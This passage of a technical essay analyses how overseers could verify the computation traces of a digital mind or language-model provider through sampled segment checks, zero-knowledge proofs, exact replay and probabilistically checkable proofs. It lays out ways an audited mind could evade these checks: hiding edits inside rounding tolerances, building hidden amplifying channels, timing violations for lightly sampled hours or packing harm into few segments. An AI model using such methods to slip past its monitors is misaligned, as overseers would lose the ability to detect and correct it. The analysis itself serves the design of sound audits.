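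The redundancy is disturbing when the audit is of a mind. If Bostrom and Shulman are right that each run of a program produces its own experience, a segment containing a tortured person would be lived at least three more times in the room. A zero-knowledge proof only partly avoids this problem, because the mind has to regenerate that second to prove anything about it.

#### A zero-knowledge segment proof

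Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a second plan, to replace the room if they come to require little enough computation. Researchers already produce them for language models, and *NanoZK* (2026) does so one layer at a time, which is close to a segment proof. But the proofs require a lot of computation. zkLLM, one of the best-known systems, takes 803 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

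Proving only a sample of segments keeps the amount of computing manageable. If proving one second of a mind's computation takes 1,000 times as much computing as running it, then proving 1,000 one-second segments would take a million seconds on the mind's own hardware, or about 3% of a year. Cankaya calculates that 100 processors from a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 zkLLM proofs a day.

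A judgement by an AI inspector would be much harder to prove, because the proof would have to cover the inspector's computation as well. If a proof fails, the overseer learns only that the mind could not prove the segment, not whether the cause was torture or a software bug. The parties would probably still need an isolated room for those cases.

Methods that need less computation hide less. *TensorCommitments* (2026) uses committed values to check selected layers of a language model, without rerunning the model or exposing all its intermediate numbers. This adds less than 1% to the running time. It catches some cheating that a fingerprint of the last layer misses, such as small edits to the prompt.

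### When honest reruns disagree

So far, "ends in Sₖ" has meant that the rerun matches the record exactly. But two honest runs on the chips used for today's AI models often produce different results.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Starting from 1,000 and adding 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds back to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but their floating-point rounding can also make a sum depend on the order of the additions. They divide each long sum among many units that work in parallel, and the order varies with the chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles together.

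The overseer can therefore use hashes to check the recorded states but not to compare the rerun with the record. AFTUNE instead treats each set of results as a long list of numbers and accepts the segment if

‖rerun − record‖ / ‖record‖ ≤ τ,

where the double bars measure the overall size of a list and τ is the tolerance. Each check starts from the recorded state, so honest differences in one segment don't carry over into the check on the next. Within a segment they do build up. Jin and colleagues found larger errors in longer segments, which is a reason to keep segments short.

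A cheat can also hide small changes within the tolerance. Jin and colleagues looked for the smallest changes to a model's intermediate values that would alter its answer. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, many of these changes were about as small as the errors in honest runs, so no tolerance could reliably separate the two. With 32-bit numbers, the errors in honest runs shrank by three to four orders of magnitude, well below the smallest successful attack. The researchers recommend at least 32 bits for checking a model's answers. Tampering with the weights during training required much larger changes, which were detectable even in the 16-bit format, although attackers have exploited tolerances in other audits of training.

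They add that the 16-bit attack is difficult in practice because the provider has to find the right change while the customer waits for an answer. A mind that seals its trace once a day would have hours to find that change.

#### Small errors that add up

A tight tolerance on every step doesn't guarantee a correct result. *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) proves that any network of a standard type has a counterpart that gives the same outputs when computed exactly, but lets a cheater produce almost any answer using errors within the tolerance.

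The twin has extra channels whose values are multiplied at each layer and added to the output at the last. In an honest run they hold zero throughout, so no test of the network's behaviour would find them. But a cheat can add a tiny number at the first layer and pass it off as rounding error. In Zamir's example, the network has 20 layers, the channel doubles 18 times, and the tolerance is 0.001. The error grows to about 262 and, after a final weight of roughly 0.15, moves the output by 40, which is enough to push an output anywhere between −20 and 20.

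Only the first layer deviates, and it stays within the tolerance, so opening more segments, or even all of them, would not help.

Ordinary networks seem less fragile. *TAO* (2025) measured how much results differ between devices for three common models. The differences were typically between one part in a million and one in 100,000, and they didn't grow systematically from the early layers to the late ones. To change an answer, a cheater would have to coordinate many tiny deviations. But Zamir argues that an auditor shouldn't assume the network is ordinary, because the party under audit may have built it.

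That warning seems to apply strongly to a mind that can modify itself, since it could create such a channel on purpose. It also has far more than 20 steps to work with, because each second of thought feeds into the next for a whole year, and it could nudge itself whenever two choices were nearly tied. No one has tested this on a mind, but I expect tolerances to be more dangerous there than in a single answer from a language model.

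#### Exact replay

Exact checks avoid this weakness because a tolerance of zero allows only one end state for each starting state and set of inputs. If every segment passes, the whole trace is therefore correct.

Cankaya argues that exact replay is possible without slowing the original work much. The audited party must record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and the number of requests it processed together. Only the last item, a single whole number, changes from moment to moment. A checker with this information can reproduce the original rounding even on a different kind of chip. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a language model with four billion parameters, using software not yet optimised for speed. Doing the same inside a zero-knowledge proof is an unsolved problem.

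An overseer could require exact replay for the audit, with the mind using a fixed order of additions from the start. The overseer would then check the segment by comparing hashes, without having to agree on a tolerance.

### Opening a path instead of a segment

Even one segment can be a lot to open. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check much less. They treat a model as a network of neurons, each of which holds a number computed from the neurons that feed it:

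aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ),

where aᵢ are the values of the feeding neurons, wᵢⱼ are the weights on the connections, and φ is a fixed function. The provider commits to all the values from one run. The customer already holds a commitment to the correct weights.

The simplest test, opening one random neuron and checking its equation, failed because two models that give different answers often differ noticeably only in their late layers. A random check in an early layer will probably pass even when the answer is wrong, and it doesn't connect the answer to the customer's question.

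So the customer follows a path instead. The check starts at a random output neuron, opens all the neurons that feed it and tests the equation. It then moves to one of those neurons at random and repeats the test, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

Anchuri and colleagues first tried this on ResNet-18, a small image classifier. They trained one copy to tell dogs from cats and another to tell dogs from squirrels, then checked the second copy's values against the first copy's weights. Over 176,100 random paths through pictures of dogs, the average mismatch along a path never fell below 0.070, where an honest run would give zero apart from rounding. A second test, on only 25 pieces of text, compared the original Llama-2-7B language model with the version its developer had tuned for chat. The weights differed by only about 5%. The mismatch was about 0.013 in the first block of layers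 and 0.267 in the last, large enough to tell the two models apart.

They then tried to forge values that would pass. On the chat model, none of about 3.5 million paths through forged traces had a mismatch below 0.37. On a tiny network for classifying irises, no forgery passed at every layer when the tolerance was 0.001, but all of them did when it was 0.308.

Committing to a run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, while a zkLLM proof took 388 seconds on the same machine. The opened data is larger than the proof, at 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB, and reveals some of the model's weights and intermediate values. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving the path in zero knowledge, which should still take much less computation than proving the whole run.

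The experiments support conclusions only about a provider who secretly runs a different model. They show that the test catches such a provider, and that a few natural ways of forging the record fail. They leave open whether the test can stop a provider who may give any answer and forge any values.

Random paths can miss a cheat who alters one neuron and computes everything after it honestly, as the adding program did after its extra 1. In a layer of N neurons, a random path hits the altered one with a probability of at most 1/N. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, as in Llama-2-7B, a 95% chance of detection would take about 12,000 paths, or roughly 40 GB of opened data.

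The path test could help show that nobody had replaced a registered digital mind with a different one. It would do little to enforce a ban on private cruelty, because the registered mind could break the ban while every neuron followed its equation, and a few scattered values would not show what it was thinking about.

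## The chance that a violation falls in the sample

The estimate of 12,000 paths comes from a calculation that applies to any spot check. For a mind's trace, the calculation uses the number of segments in the trace (N), the number of bad segments (b), and the number of segments the overseer opens (s). We assume for now that every segment has the same chance of selection and that a bad segment always fails its check. The mind then escapes detection only if the sample contains no bad segments.

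### The formula

Suppose a trace has ten segments, two of them bad, and the overseer opens three at random. The first pick misses both bad segments with probability 8/10. If it does, seven of the remaining nine segments are good, so the second pick misses with probability 7/9. If that also misses, the third misses with probability 6/8. The product of these probabilities is 0.47, so the overseer finds at least one bad segment 53% of the time.

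Counting gives the same answer. There are 120 ways to choose three segments from ten, and 56 of them include only good segments; 56/120 is 0.47. For any trace,

detection probability = 1 − C(N − b, s) / C(N, s),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If the overseer opens more segments than there are good ones, detection is certain.

This is awkward to compute with millions of segments. But when the sample is a small part of the trace, removing a few segments hardly changes the proportion of bad ones, so each pick misses with a probability of about 1 − b/N. That gives

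detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − b/N)^s.

The approximation would be exact if the overseer could pick the same segment twice. Real samples don't repeat, so the true probability is slightly higher. To find the sample needed for a detection probability P, solve for s:

s ≈ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − b/N).

If 1% of the segments are bad, checking 299 segments chosen at random is enough to give the overseer a 95% chance of detecting at least one bad segment.

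*On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, describes a shortcut for election officials called the Rule of Three, which is to test enough items that you would expect to find three bad ones. The chance of finding none is then about e⁻³, or 5%. If 1% of the items are bad, the rule gives a sample of 300 items.

### Why the size of the trace hardly matters

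The approximate formula depends on the bad fraction b/N but not on N separately. Aslam and colleagues compare this to well-mixed sand in which a small fraction of the grains are black. A handful will probably contain a black grain whether it comes from a cup, a bucket or a beach.

If 1% of segments are bad, a 95% chance of catching at least one requires a sample of 258 segments from a trace of 1,000, 294 from a trace of 10,000, and 299 from the mind's year of 31,536,000. Shorter traces require slightly smaller samples because the sample is a noticeable fraction of the trace.

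A rule such as "check 1% of everything" therefore makes little sense. By the Rule of Three, a 1% sample gives 95% detection only if at least 300 items are bad, regardless of the total. Aslam and colleagues make this point about election laws that fix a percentage. For a trace of 1,000 segments with ten bad ones, a 1% sample would include at least one bad segment less than 10% of the time.

### Lost files and lost seconds

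Computer scientists have used the same arithmetic to audit storage companies since *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007). A customer attaches a tag to each block of a file, uploads the file and tags, and deletes the local copy. To check later whether the company still has the whole file, the customer asks about a random set of blocks instead of downloading everything. The company combines those blocks and their tags into a short answer that the customer can verify.

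*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, a longer account of the method by Ateniese and colleagues, gives the example of a file with 10,000 blocks. If the company has corrupted 1% of them, a check of 460 blocks will detect the corruption more than 99% of the time. Checking a sample of a 64 MB file at that confidence level took 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for checking every block.

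Random spot checks work well against a company that deletes files to resell the space, because it has to delete a lot to make money, but they work badly against a company that has lost one block and wants to hide it. Even that loss may matter, because changing a single bit can destroy an encrypted file, as *Robust Remote Data Checking* (Curtmola, Khan and Burns, 2008) points out.

The remedy is an error-correcting code, which adds redundant blocks that the customer can use to rebuild missing ones. In one design, every 128 blocks get 12 extra ones, so the company can ruin the file only by deleting at least 13 blocks from the same group. The customer hides which blocks belong together, so the company would have to delete many at random, and the customer would almost certainly notice in a spot check. Ateniese and colleagues found that with 1,137 checks on 140,000 blocks, the company had less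 than one chance in 100,000 of damaging the file undetected, however many blocks it deleted.

An overseer of minds can't use this remedy. A code could restore a lost boundary state, but nothing can undo a second of torture. Encoding the saved states also wouldn't turn one bad segment into several. Lim and Yong note that their committed traces have no encoding that would spread a single fault across many segments, and that a stronger proof of each segment doesn't help if the sample misses the bad one.

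### An hour, and a second, in a year

Suppose the mind spends one hour of its year simulating a person in agony, and each of the 3,600 seconds would fail its check. The bad fraction is 3,600/31,536,000, or about 0.011%. For 95% detection, the approximate formula gives a sample of about 26,240 segments, and a more exact one from Aslam and colleagues gives 26,230. Either sample is about 0.083% of the trace, or a little over seven hours of thinking. The sample of 1,000 used so far would include any of the bad seconds only 10.8% of the time.

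| Length of violation | Bad segments | Detection with 26,240 samples | Samples for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 | 0.083% | 29.96 million |
| 1 minute | 60 | 4.9% | 1.54 million |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 95% | 26,240 |
| 1 day | 86,400 | Over 99.99% | 1,092 |

If only one segment is bad, the probability of detecting it equals the fraction of the trace that the overseer opens. To catch a one-second violation in a year-long trace 95% of the time, the overseer has to check 95% of the trace. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues, 2025) uses the fraction of states checked as the audit's confidence level, which is correct for one bad state but underestimates the chance of detection when there are several.

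The chance of catching a violation depends on the number of bad segments, which can be much smaller than the harm suggests. If the mind runs its victim at a thousand times human speed, an hour of agony takes 3.6 seconds on the machine's clock and fits into four segments. The sample of 26,240 would catch that about 0.33% of the time. The mind would need enough computing power to run the victim that fast, so the overseer could limit the problem by defining segments by amount of computation instead of clock time. A violator could also fit a lot of harm into few segments by simulating many victims at once for one second.

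Whether 26,240 segments is a lot to check depends on the method. Rerunning them all would take seven hours of computing. Proving them all, at 1,000 times the original computing, would take 83% of the year on the mind's own hardware, while proving a sample of 1,000 would take 3%.

### Cutting the trace more finely

The overseer can reduce that work by using shorter segments. To see why, look at the sample from the side of the violation. If the overseer checks a fraction f of the trace, each bad segment has a chance f of being in the sample, and a violation that fills k segments therefore meets detection with probability

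1 − (1 − f)^k, approximately.

Halving the segment length doubles k while f stays the same, so the same amount of checking is more likely to catch the violation. The overseer can instead keep the detection probability fixed and check less. The next table shows what a 95% chance of detecting the hour-long violation requires, assuming that the violation begins at a segment boundary.

| Segment length | Segments to open | Thinking to check | Share of the year |
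|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8,322 | 347 days | 95% |
| 1 minute | 25,600 | 18 days | 4.9% |
| 1 second | 26,230 | 7.3 hours | 0.083% |
| 0.1 second | 26,240 | 44 minutes | 0.0083% |

Once the segments are much shorter than the violation, shortening them further barely changes how many the auditor must open, but each one takes less work to check. Election auditors can save work in the same way by checking individual ballots instead of recounting whole precincts.

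If the overseer checks the same share of the year, dividing the trace into shorter segments makes a violation easier to catch only when the violation then spans more segments. A one-second violation is no easier to catch with one-minute segments than with one-hour segments, because it fits inside one segment either way. Shortening the segments from one second to a tenth of a second does help, because the violation then fills ten segments, but a violator who needs only a tenth of a second is no more likely to be caught than before.

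The main limit is that the mind has to save and commit to every boundary state, including the ones nobody opens. If each state is 1 GB and each segment lasts a tenth of a second, this would take 315 million GB of storage a year. Some of the time needed is also fixed, however many segments are sampled. Lim and Yong found that for a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, committing to all the boundaries and proving the two compulsory end segments took 62.5 seconds before any random segment was added. The total was 277 seconds with five random segments and 1,256 seconds with all 45.

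A rough calculation shows where to stop. Suppose saving one state takes w seconds of computing, and checking a segment takes m times as much computing as running it did. The trace lasts T seconds, the overseer wants to catch violations lasting d seconds, and each segment lasts L seconds. By the Rule of Three, the overseer opens about 3T/d segments, so

total computing ≈ (3T/d) × mL + (T/L) × w.

Longer segments increase the first term and reduce the second, and the sum is smallest when L = √(wd/3m). For an hour-long violation and a saving time of a hundredth of a second, the best length is about 3.5 seconds if the overseer reruns segments (m = 1) and 0.11 seconds if the mind proves them (m = 1,000). With 0.11-second segments, saving and proving would take 18% of the year's computing, compared with 84% for one-second segments. If each proof also needed a fixed amount of computing, both totals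 would be higher.

### When the check can miss

Real tests sometimes pass a bad segment. If the test flags an opened bad segment with probability r, then

detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − r × b/N)^s.

A test that works half the time therefore doubles the sample.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit for catching language-model providers who save money by secretly running a smaller model or using less precise arithmetic. The audit can work even if the test usually misses a violation. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. After receiving an answer, the auditor identifies itself and demands a proof of how the provider produced that answer. The provider doesn't know in advance which requests come from the auditor, so it can't behave well only for those.

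Honest runs differ slightly because of rounding, so the test measures how far apart two runs are. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The provider commits to the logits from its own run. For an audited request, a trusted program reruns the model at full precision and compares the two sets of logits at every step. The program makes the model choose the same tokens as in the provider's run, because a single different token could change the rest of the answer. The test flags the request if the logits are far apart at too many steps.

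For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the distance (on a scale from 0 to 1) exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps in honest runs. It exceeded 0.1 at 1.7% of steps when the provider used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and at 11% when the provider substituted an 8-billion-parameter model.

Judging a single request is harder. Guo and colleagues set the thresholds to flag no more than about one honest request in 100,000. At those thresholds, across four models and three sets of questions, the test flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of requests run with 8-bit numbers. It flagged 42% to 99% of those answered by a smaller model.

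To work out how many requests to audit, they assume that the test catches a bad request only 1% of the time and that the provider cheats on 10% of requests. Each audited request then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, and 95% detection takes

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000 requests.

This is a very small number for a service that answers billions of requests a day, even though the trusted rerun took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer.

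The 10% figure depends on an assumption about motive, because a provider who wants to cut costs has to cheat often, but a mind that wants to torture someone doesn't. The hour-long violation covers 0.011% of the year. With a test that catches 1% of bad segments, the overseer would have to open about 2.6 million segments, or 8% of the trace, to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Even if the overseer opened the entire year, the test would catch a one-second violation only 1% of the time, and a violation would have to fill 299 segments for detection to reach 95%.

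Even these figures assume that the test's misses are independent. A test that fails to detect suffering in an unusual kind of victim may fail in all 3,600 segments for the same reason, and then a larger sample adds nothing. I think this is the more serious worry for a ban on simulated suffering, since the mind would have a year to look for a victim whose suffering the test misses.

#### False alarms

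A larger sample also raises the chance of falsely flagging an honest mind. At one false alarm per 100,000 segments, a sample of 26,240 would flag an honest mind 23% of the time. Guo and colleagues extrapolated the one-in-100,000 rate from only thousands of honest requests, none of which caused a false alarm.

An auditor can tolerate a few flags to avoid rejecting honest providers. Suppose it checks 3,000 requests a day and rejects a provider only if at least four are flagged, which would happen to an honest provider on fewer than one day in ten million. A provider who cheats on 10% of requests, with a 1% chance that each cheat is flagged, produces only about three flags a day. Requiring four flags instead of one therefore lowers the chance of catching it on a given day from 95% to about 35%. This hardly matters over a month of daily audits, because the provider would have to stay below four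 flags on all 30 days to escape rejection.

A mind that breaks the rule once doesn't face 30 audits. If the overseer ignores up to three flags, it needs a larger sample to keep a 95% chance of detecting the hour-long violation. The sample would have to contain 7.75 bad segments on average instead of three, which takes about 68,000 segments even with a test that never misses. It may be better to investigate each flagged segment with a slower, more accurate test.

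### Unequal sampling rates

The overseer may want to check some segments more often than others. If segment i enters the sample with probability pᵢ, independently of the rest, the mind escapes only if every bad segment stays out, so

detection probability = 1 − the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all the bad segments.

Suppose the mind exchanges no messages during a third of the year, and the overseer thinks private cruelty is more likely then. The overseer checks 0.2% of the quiet seconds and 0.025% of the others, which takes about the same work as checking 0.083% of everything. The overseer then has a 99.9% chance of detecting a violation that fills a quiet hour, but only a 59% chance if it fills a busy hour, so a mind that knows the rates will wait for a busy hour. The right rates therefore depend on what the violator stands to gain from each segment.

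Sampling every segment at the same rate can also be a mistake when segments differ in size. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, study an Ohio congressional race with 640 precincts, the largest of which had more than 12 times as many votes as the smallest. They suppose that a cheat has to overcome a 1% margin and will change at most a fifth of the votes in any precinct. If the precincts were all the same size, the cheat would have to corrupt 16 of them, and a random sample of 93 precincts would have a 92% chance of catching this. With the actual sizes, corrupting the seven largest precincts is enough, and the chance falls to 67%. Checking large precincts more often restores the 92% chance with about the same number of precincts. Segments of a trace would also differ in size if the overseer divided it into equal time intervals and the mind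 thought faster at some times than at others.

Never checking part of a trace is dangerous if the violator knows which part it is. *NanoZK* proposes spending a limited proof budget on the layers of a language model where changes affect the output most. When the budget covers half the layers, this selection captures 9.6 percentage points more of the total sensitivity than a random one, on average over three models. But a provider who knew which layers were selected could cheat in the others without risk of detection, so the auditor would have to keep the selection secret.

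The overseer may also suspect particular segments. Aslam and colleagues consider a losing candidate who picks some precincts to recount. They don't count those picks in the calculation, because the candidate may choose badly, and they still draw a full random sample from the remaining precincts. An overseer who checks suspected segments should do the same.

### Repeated audits

A persistent violator faces the draw more than once. If each audit has detection probability P and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of k audits succeeds is

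1 − (1 − P)^k.

In Lim and Yong's test on the 70-billion-parameter model, each audit always checked two segments and sampled three of the 161 between them. If exactly one of those 161 is faulty, an audit finds it with probability 3/161, or 1.86%. A provider who repeats the same fault in every run has a 50% chance of being caught after 37 audits and a 95% chance after 160. If the sample were 20 segments, a single audit would have a 12.4% chance of finding the fault.

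Repeated draws are an inefficient way to examine one trace. Drawing three segments 160 times takes 480 picks, many of them repeats, while a single draw of 153 different segments gives the same 95% chance of catching the violation. Repeated draws help when the violator repeats the violation in a new trace. If a mind tortures someone for one hour every year and the overseer samples 1,000 segments of each year's trace, the mind has a 95% chance of being caught within 27 years. By then the overseer will have opened 27,000 segments, about as many as a single audit would need for the same chance of catching one such hour. Spreading the checks over 27 years therefore doesn't reduce the work, and it gives the mind time to harm 27 people.

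### Requests that share a sample

The formula for repeated audits fails if the samples aren't independent. Lim and Yong's method can pack several customers' requests into one trace, which reduces the work per request. On the 1.1-billion-parameter model, a proof for twelve requests took 182 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for one. But each segment of the packed trace covers a stage of the computation for all twelve requests. If the provider cheats at the same stage in every request, there is only one bad segment, and the sample either includes it or misses it for all twelve.

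Suppose a provider does this on 160 requests to the 70-billion-parameter model. With a separate audit for each request, the chance of detection is 95%. If the provider packs the requests twelve at a time, there are only 14 audits, and the chance falls to 23%. Lim and Yong warn that counting requests in this calculation overstates how often the provider risks detection.

The same mistake is possible with minds that copy themselves. Suppose 100 copies, each with its own trace, all torture someone during the same hour of the year. An overseer who draws one list of 1,000 seconds and opens those seconds in every trace still has only a 10.8% chance of catching any of the copies, despite opening 100,000 segments. With a separate list for each copy, the chance of catching at least one is over 99.99%. Hashing each copy's commitment together with the beacon value would produce separate lists, as long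 as the commitments differ.

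## What a full proof adds and what it costs

Random sampling works worst when a long trace contains only one bad segment. Even a sample of 26,240 segments from the mind's year would almost always miss it. In a full proof, the prover encodes the trace before committing to it, so the verifier would catch the bad segment almost every time while also reading only a tiny part of the committed data.

### Cut-and-choose

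Cut-and-choose is a simple protocol that does not use the encoding. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions* (Rothblum, 2026) describes it for a computation of T steps. The prover and verifier agree on the starting state, and the prover claims a final state. The prover then sends the state at the midpoint, and the verifier picks one half of the computation at random. The prover sends the state at the midpoint of that half, the verifier picks again, and so on until only one step is left, which the verifier runs.

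The program from earlier should add 3 at every step, so four steps from 0 should lead to 12. Suppose a cheat claims 13 and sends 7 as the midpoint. The first half of this claim is false, because two steps from 0 lead to 6, but the second half, from 7 to 13, is true. If the verifier picks the second half, every later claim is true and the cheat passes. If the verifier picks the first half, the cheat sends 3 as its midpoint and again has an even chance of escaping. Only the step from 3 to 7 exposes the cheat, and the verifier reaches it one time in four.

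A longer computation has log₂ T rounds, and the cheat escapes in each with probability 1/2, so the chance of catching it is

(1/2)^(log₂ T) = 1/T.

For the year of thinking, this chance is about one in 32 million, the same as for opening one segment at random. A longer violation doesn't improve the odds. If the mind's state included a flag that records any violation, the mind could clear it in one false step, just as it could reset the counter described earlier.

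The prover runs the computation once, then does less than half a run of extra work to find the later midpoints. For the year-long computation, it sends about 25 states, or 25 GB if each state is 1 GB. But to have a 95% chance of catching one false step, the verifier would have to repeat the protocol about 3T times, which takes far more work than rerunning the whole computation.

### Spreading one error over the whole record

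Many full proofs also use spot checks, but they check an encoded trace, in which one wrong number in the original trace changes almost every entry. To encode a trace of T numbers, the prover finds the one polynomial of degree below T that passes through them all and evaluates it at, say, 4T positions. This encoding is a Reed–Solomon code, a standard error-correcting code. The prover then commits to the longer list with a Merkle tree.

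Suppose the trace is 0, 3, 6. The polynomial through these numbers is 3x. If a cheat adds 4 in the second step, the trace becomes 0, 3, 7 and the polynomial becomes 3x + x(x − 1)/2. These are the two encoded lists:

| Position x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 33 |
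| One false step | 0 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 18 | 25 | 33 | 42 | 52 | 63 | 75 | 88 |

The traces differ in one number out of three, but the encoded lists differ in ten out of twelve.

The same happens at any length. If two different polynomials have degree below T, so does their difference, which can therefore be zero at no more than T − 1 positions. The two encoded lists agree on less than a quarter of their 4T entries. One random look misses the difference with probability below 1/4, and 30 looks all miss it with probability below

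(1/4)³⁰ = 2⁻⁶⁰,

or about one in a billion billion. The number of looks doesn't depend on T, so 30 would do for a century of thinking as well as for a year. Real systems work with remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the entries from growing.

### What this sketch leaves out

The overseer doesn't have the honest list to compare with, so a real proof has to check the steps. Write A(x) for the polynomial that the prover committed to. For the adding program, the quantity

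C(x) = A(x + 1) − A(x) − 3

has to be zero at x = 0 and x = 1, the two steps of the trace. A polynomial is zero at both places exactly when it is a multiple of x(x − 1). The prover therefore commits to a second polynomial, Q, and the verifier checks at random positions that C(x) = Q(x) · x(x − 1).

In the honest trace, C and Q are both zero everywhere. In the false trace, C(x) = x, which is 0 at the correct step and 1 at the false step. No polynomial Q can make x equal to Q(x) · x(x − 1), so the two sides agree at only a few positions, whichever Q the cheater commits to.

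But a cheating prover might not commit to a polynomial at all. It could fill the second list with the values of 1/(x − 1), which satisfy the equation at every position after the trace. The verifier must therefore also test that each list is close to a low-degree polynomial. In a common test called FRI, published in 2018, the prover uses random numbers from the verifier to fold the list in half repeatedly until it is short enough to read in full. The verifier checks a few random places in every fold.

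Each look in this test proves less than the simple bound suggests, so real systems use more looks. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses 128. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover for language models with an error of 2⁻¹⁰³, where 30 of the 103 bits come from a puzzle that makes each attempt require a lot of computation. With an error this small, the prover can safely derive the challenge from its own commitment, without a beacon, because resealing in private until a lucky sample came up would take the equivalent of about 10³¹ attempts.

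#### Mixing the halves

Most provers for large language models also use a technique called sumcheck, which repairs cut-and-choose directly. Suppose the prover claims that a long list of numbers adds up to H. Cut-and-choose would keep one half of the list and drop the other. In sumcheck the verifier picks a random number r and mixes the halves, replacing each pair of entries a and b with (1 − r)a + rb. The new list is half as long, and its correct sum is

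g(r) = (1 − r) × (sum of first half) + r × (sum of second half).

Before seeing r, the prover must state the sums of both halves, which fixes the line g. The verifier checks that the two sums add to H. If H is false, the prover's line must differ from the true one, and two different lines cross at most once. The false claim therefore stays false unless the verifier happens to pick the crossing point as r. In Sable, r has about 2¹²⁴ possible values.

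An error in either half therefore carries over into the next round. The last round leaves one number that depends on every entry in the original list, and the verifier checks that number against the encoded commitment.

### From probabilistically checkable proofs to working systems

In 1991, László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy showed in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* how to encode the record of any computation so that a checker need read only a few random places. They suggested that one reliable personal computer could monitor many supercomputers this way. The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), proved in 1992, reduced the number of bits the checker must read to a constant.

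These results assume that the encoded record stays fixed while the verifier reads it. If only the prover holds the record, it could make up each answer to suit the question. In 1992 Joe Kilian solved this by having the prover commit to the encoded record with a Merkle tree before the verifier chooses where to look. In a spot-check audit, the prover also commits before the verifier chooses, but the trace is not encoded.

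According to Rothblum, the communication in Kilian's system grows only as a power of log T and doesn't depend on how much memory the computation uses. Rothblum's own system relies on a weaker cryptographic assumption, but its communication grows in proportion to memory, which is a serious drawback for a mind whose states each take up a gigabyte or more.

These guarantees depend on the encoding. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite the PCP theorem to support random checks on AI training, but the commitments they propose are Merkle roots of the intermediate values themselves. Hashing fixes those values without spreading an error among them, so a single false step would be as hard to find as in any other unencoded trace.

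### Why the prover cannot skip the unsampled steps

Each encoded entry outside the trace depends on every number in the trace, so a prover that left out one step could not compute those entries. If the prover could change a step without changing most of the encoded list, a verifier that checked only a few entries would usually miss an error in that step. The prover has to encode the whole trace however few entries the verifier checks.

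In Sable, a proof for a language model with 32 billion parameters, covering 4,096 tokens (pieces of words), takes 92.5 seconds. The last pass, in which the prover answers the random looks, takes about 11 of those seconds. Removing every look would save at most about 12% of the time and make the proof worthless. But in a spot check, proving half as many segments roughly halves the proving work.

Cutting the data into pieces doesn't avoid this work. *Main Trace Commitment* describes the method used by Succinct, a company whose software proves that ordinary programs ran correctly. The prover joins the data from the whole trace into one array, cuts it into pieces, typically of two or four million entries, then encodes each piece and hashes the results into Merkle trees. In Solberg's system, each random check opens an entry from every encoded column.

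A full proof also covers much more data than the boundary states that a spot-check audit stores, because it has to account for every intermediate value (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). Proving one step of fine-tuning for a seven-billion-parameter model used 2.9 TB of graphics memory in total, which fitted on an 80 GB processor only because the prover worked through one layer at a time. Committing and proving took 463 seconds on a powerful server processor for a single polynomial with 2²⁸ coefficients, about 1.1 GB of data. The arithmetic adds to the computation, because proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits, while AI chips are built for 8 or 16.

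### Sampled and full proofs of the same run

Lim and Yong recorded one run of the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama and proved different numbers of the run's 47 segments, always including the first and last. The last column gives the chance of catching one bad segment among the other 45.

| Random segments | Seal and prove | Verify | Proof size | Chance of catching one bad segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
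| 0 | 62.5 s | 0.9 s | 75.5 KiB | 0% |
| 2 | 159.1 s | 1.5 s | 1.25 MiB | 4.4% |
| 5 | 276.8 s | 1.7 s | 1.77 MiB | 11.1% |
| 10 | 324.7 s | 3.7 s | 5.08 MiB | 22.2% |
| 45 | 1,256.1 s | 17.7 s | 25.98 MiB | 100% |

Proving all 45 segments takes 4.5 times as long as proving five random ones, but it raises the chance of catching a lone bad segment ninefold, from 11.1% to 100%, so the full proof is the better choice if that is the threat. Against a provider that corrupts 23 of the 45 segments, five random ones already give a 98% chance of detection, and proving the other 40 adds almost nothing. The timings are single measurements, and segments vary in size, which is probably why going from five segments to ten added only 48 seconds.

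These times exclude the 88 seconds it took to produce the trace. Including them raises the sampled audit's time to 27% of the full audit's. In the run with a 70-billion-parameter model, producing the trace took 48,706 seconds, or 97.4% of the per-inference time. Sealing the trace and proving five of its 163 segments took 1,259 seconds, so eliminating the proof entirely would have shortened the 13.9-hour job by less than 3%. Producing the trace was slow because the software ran the model on a single processor thread, using integer arithmetic with 64 bits for every weight. Running the model faster would have saved much more time than proving fewer segments.

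#### Sharing a proof

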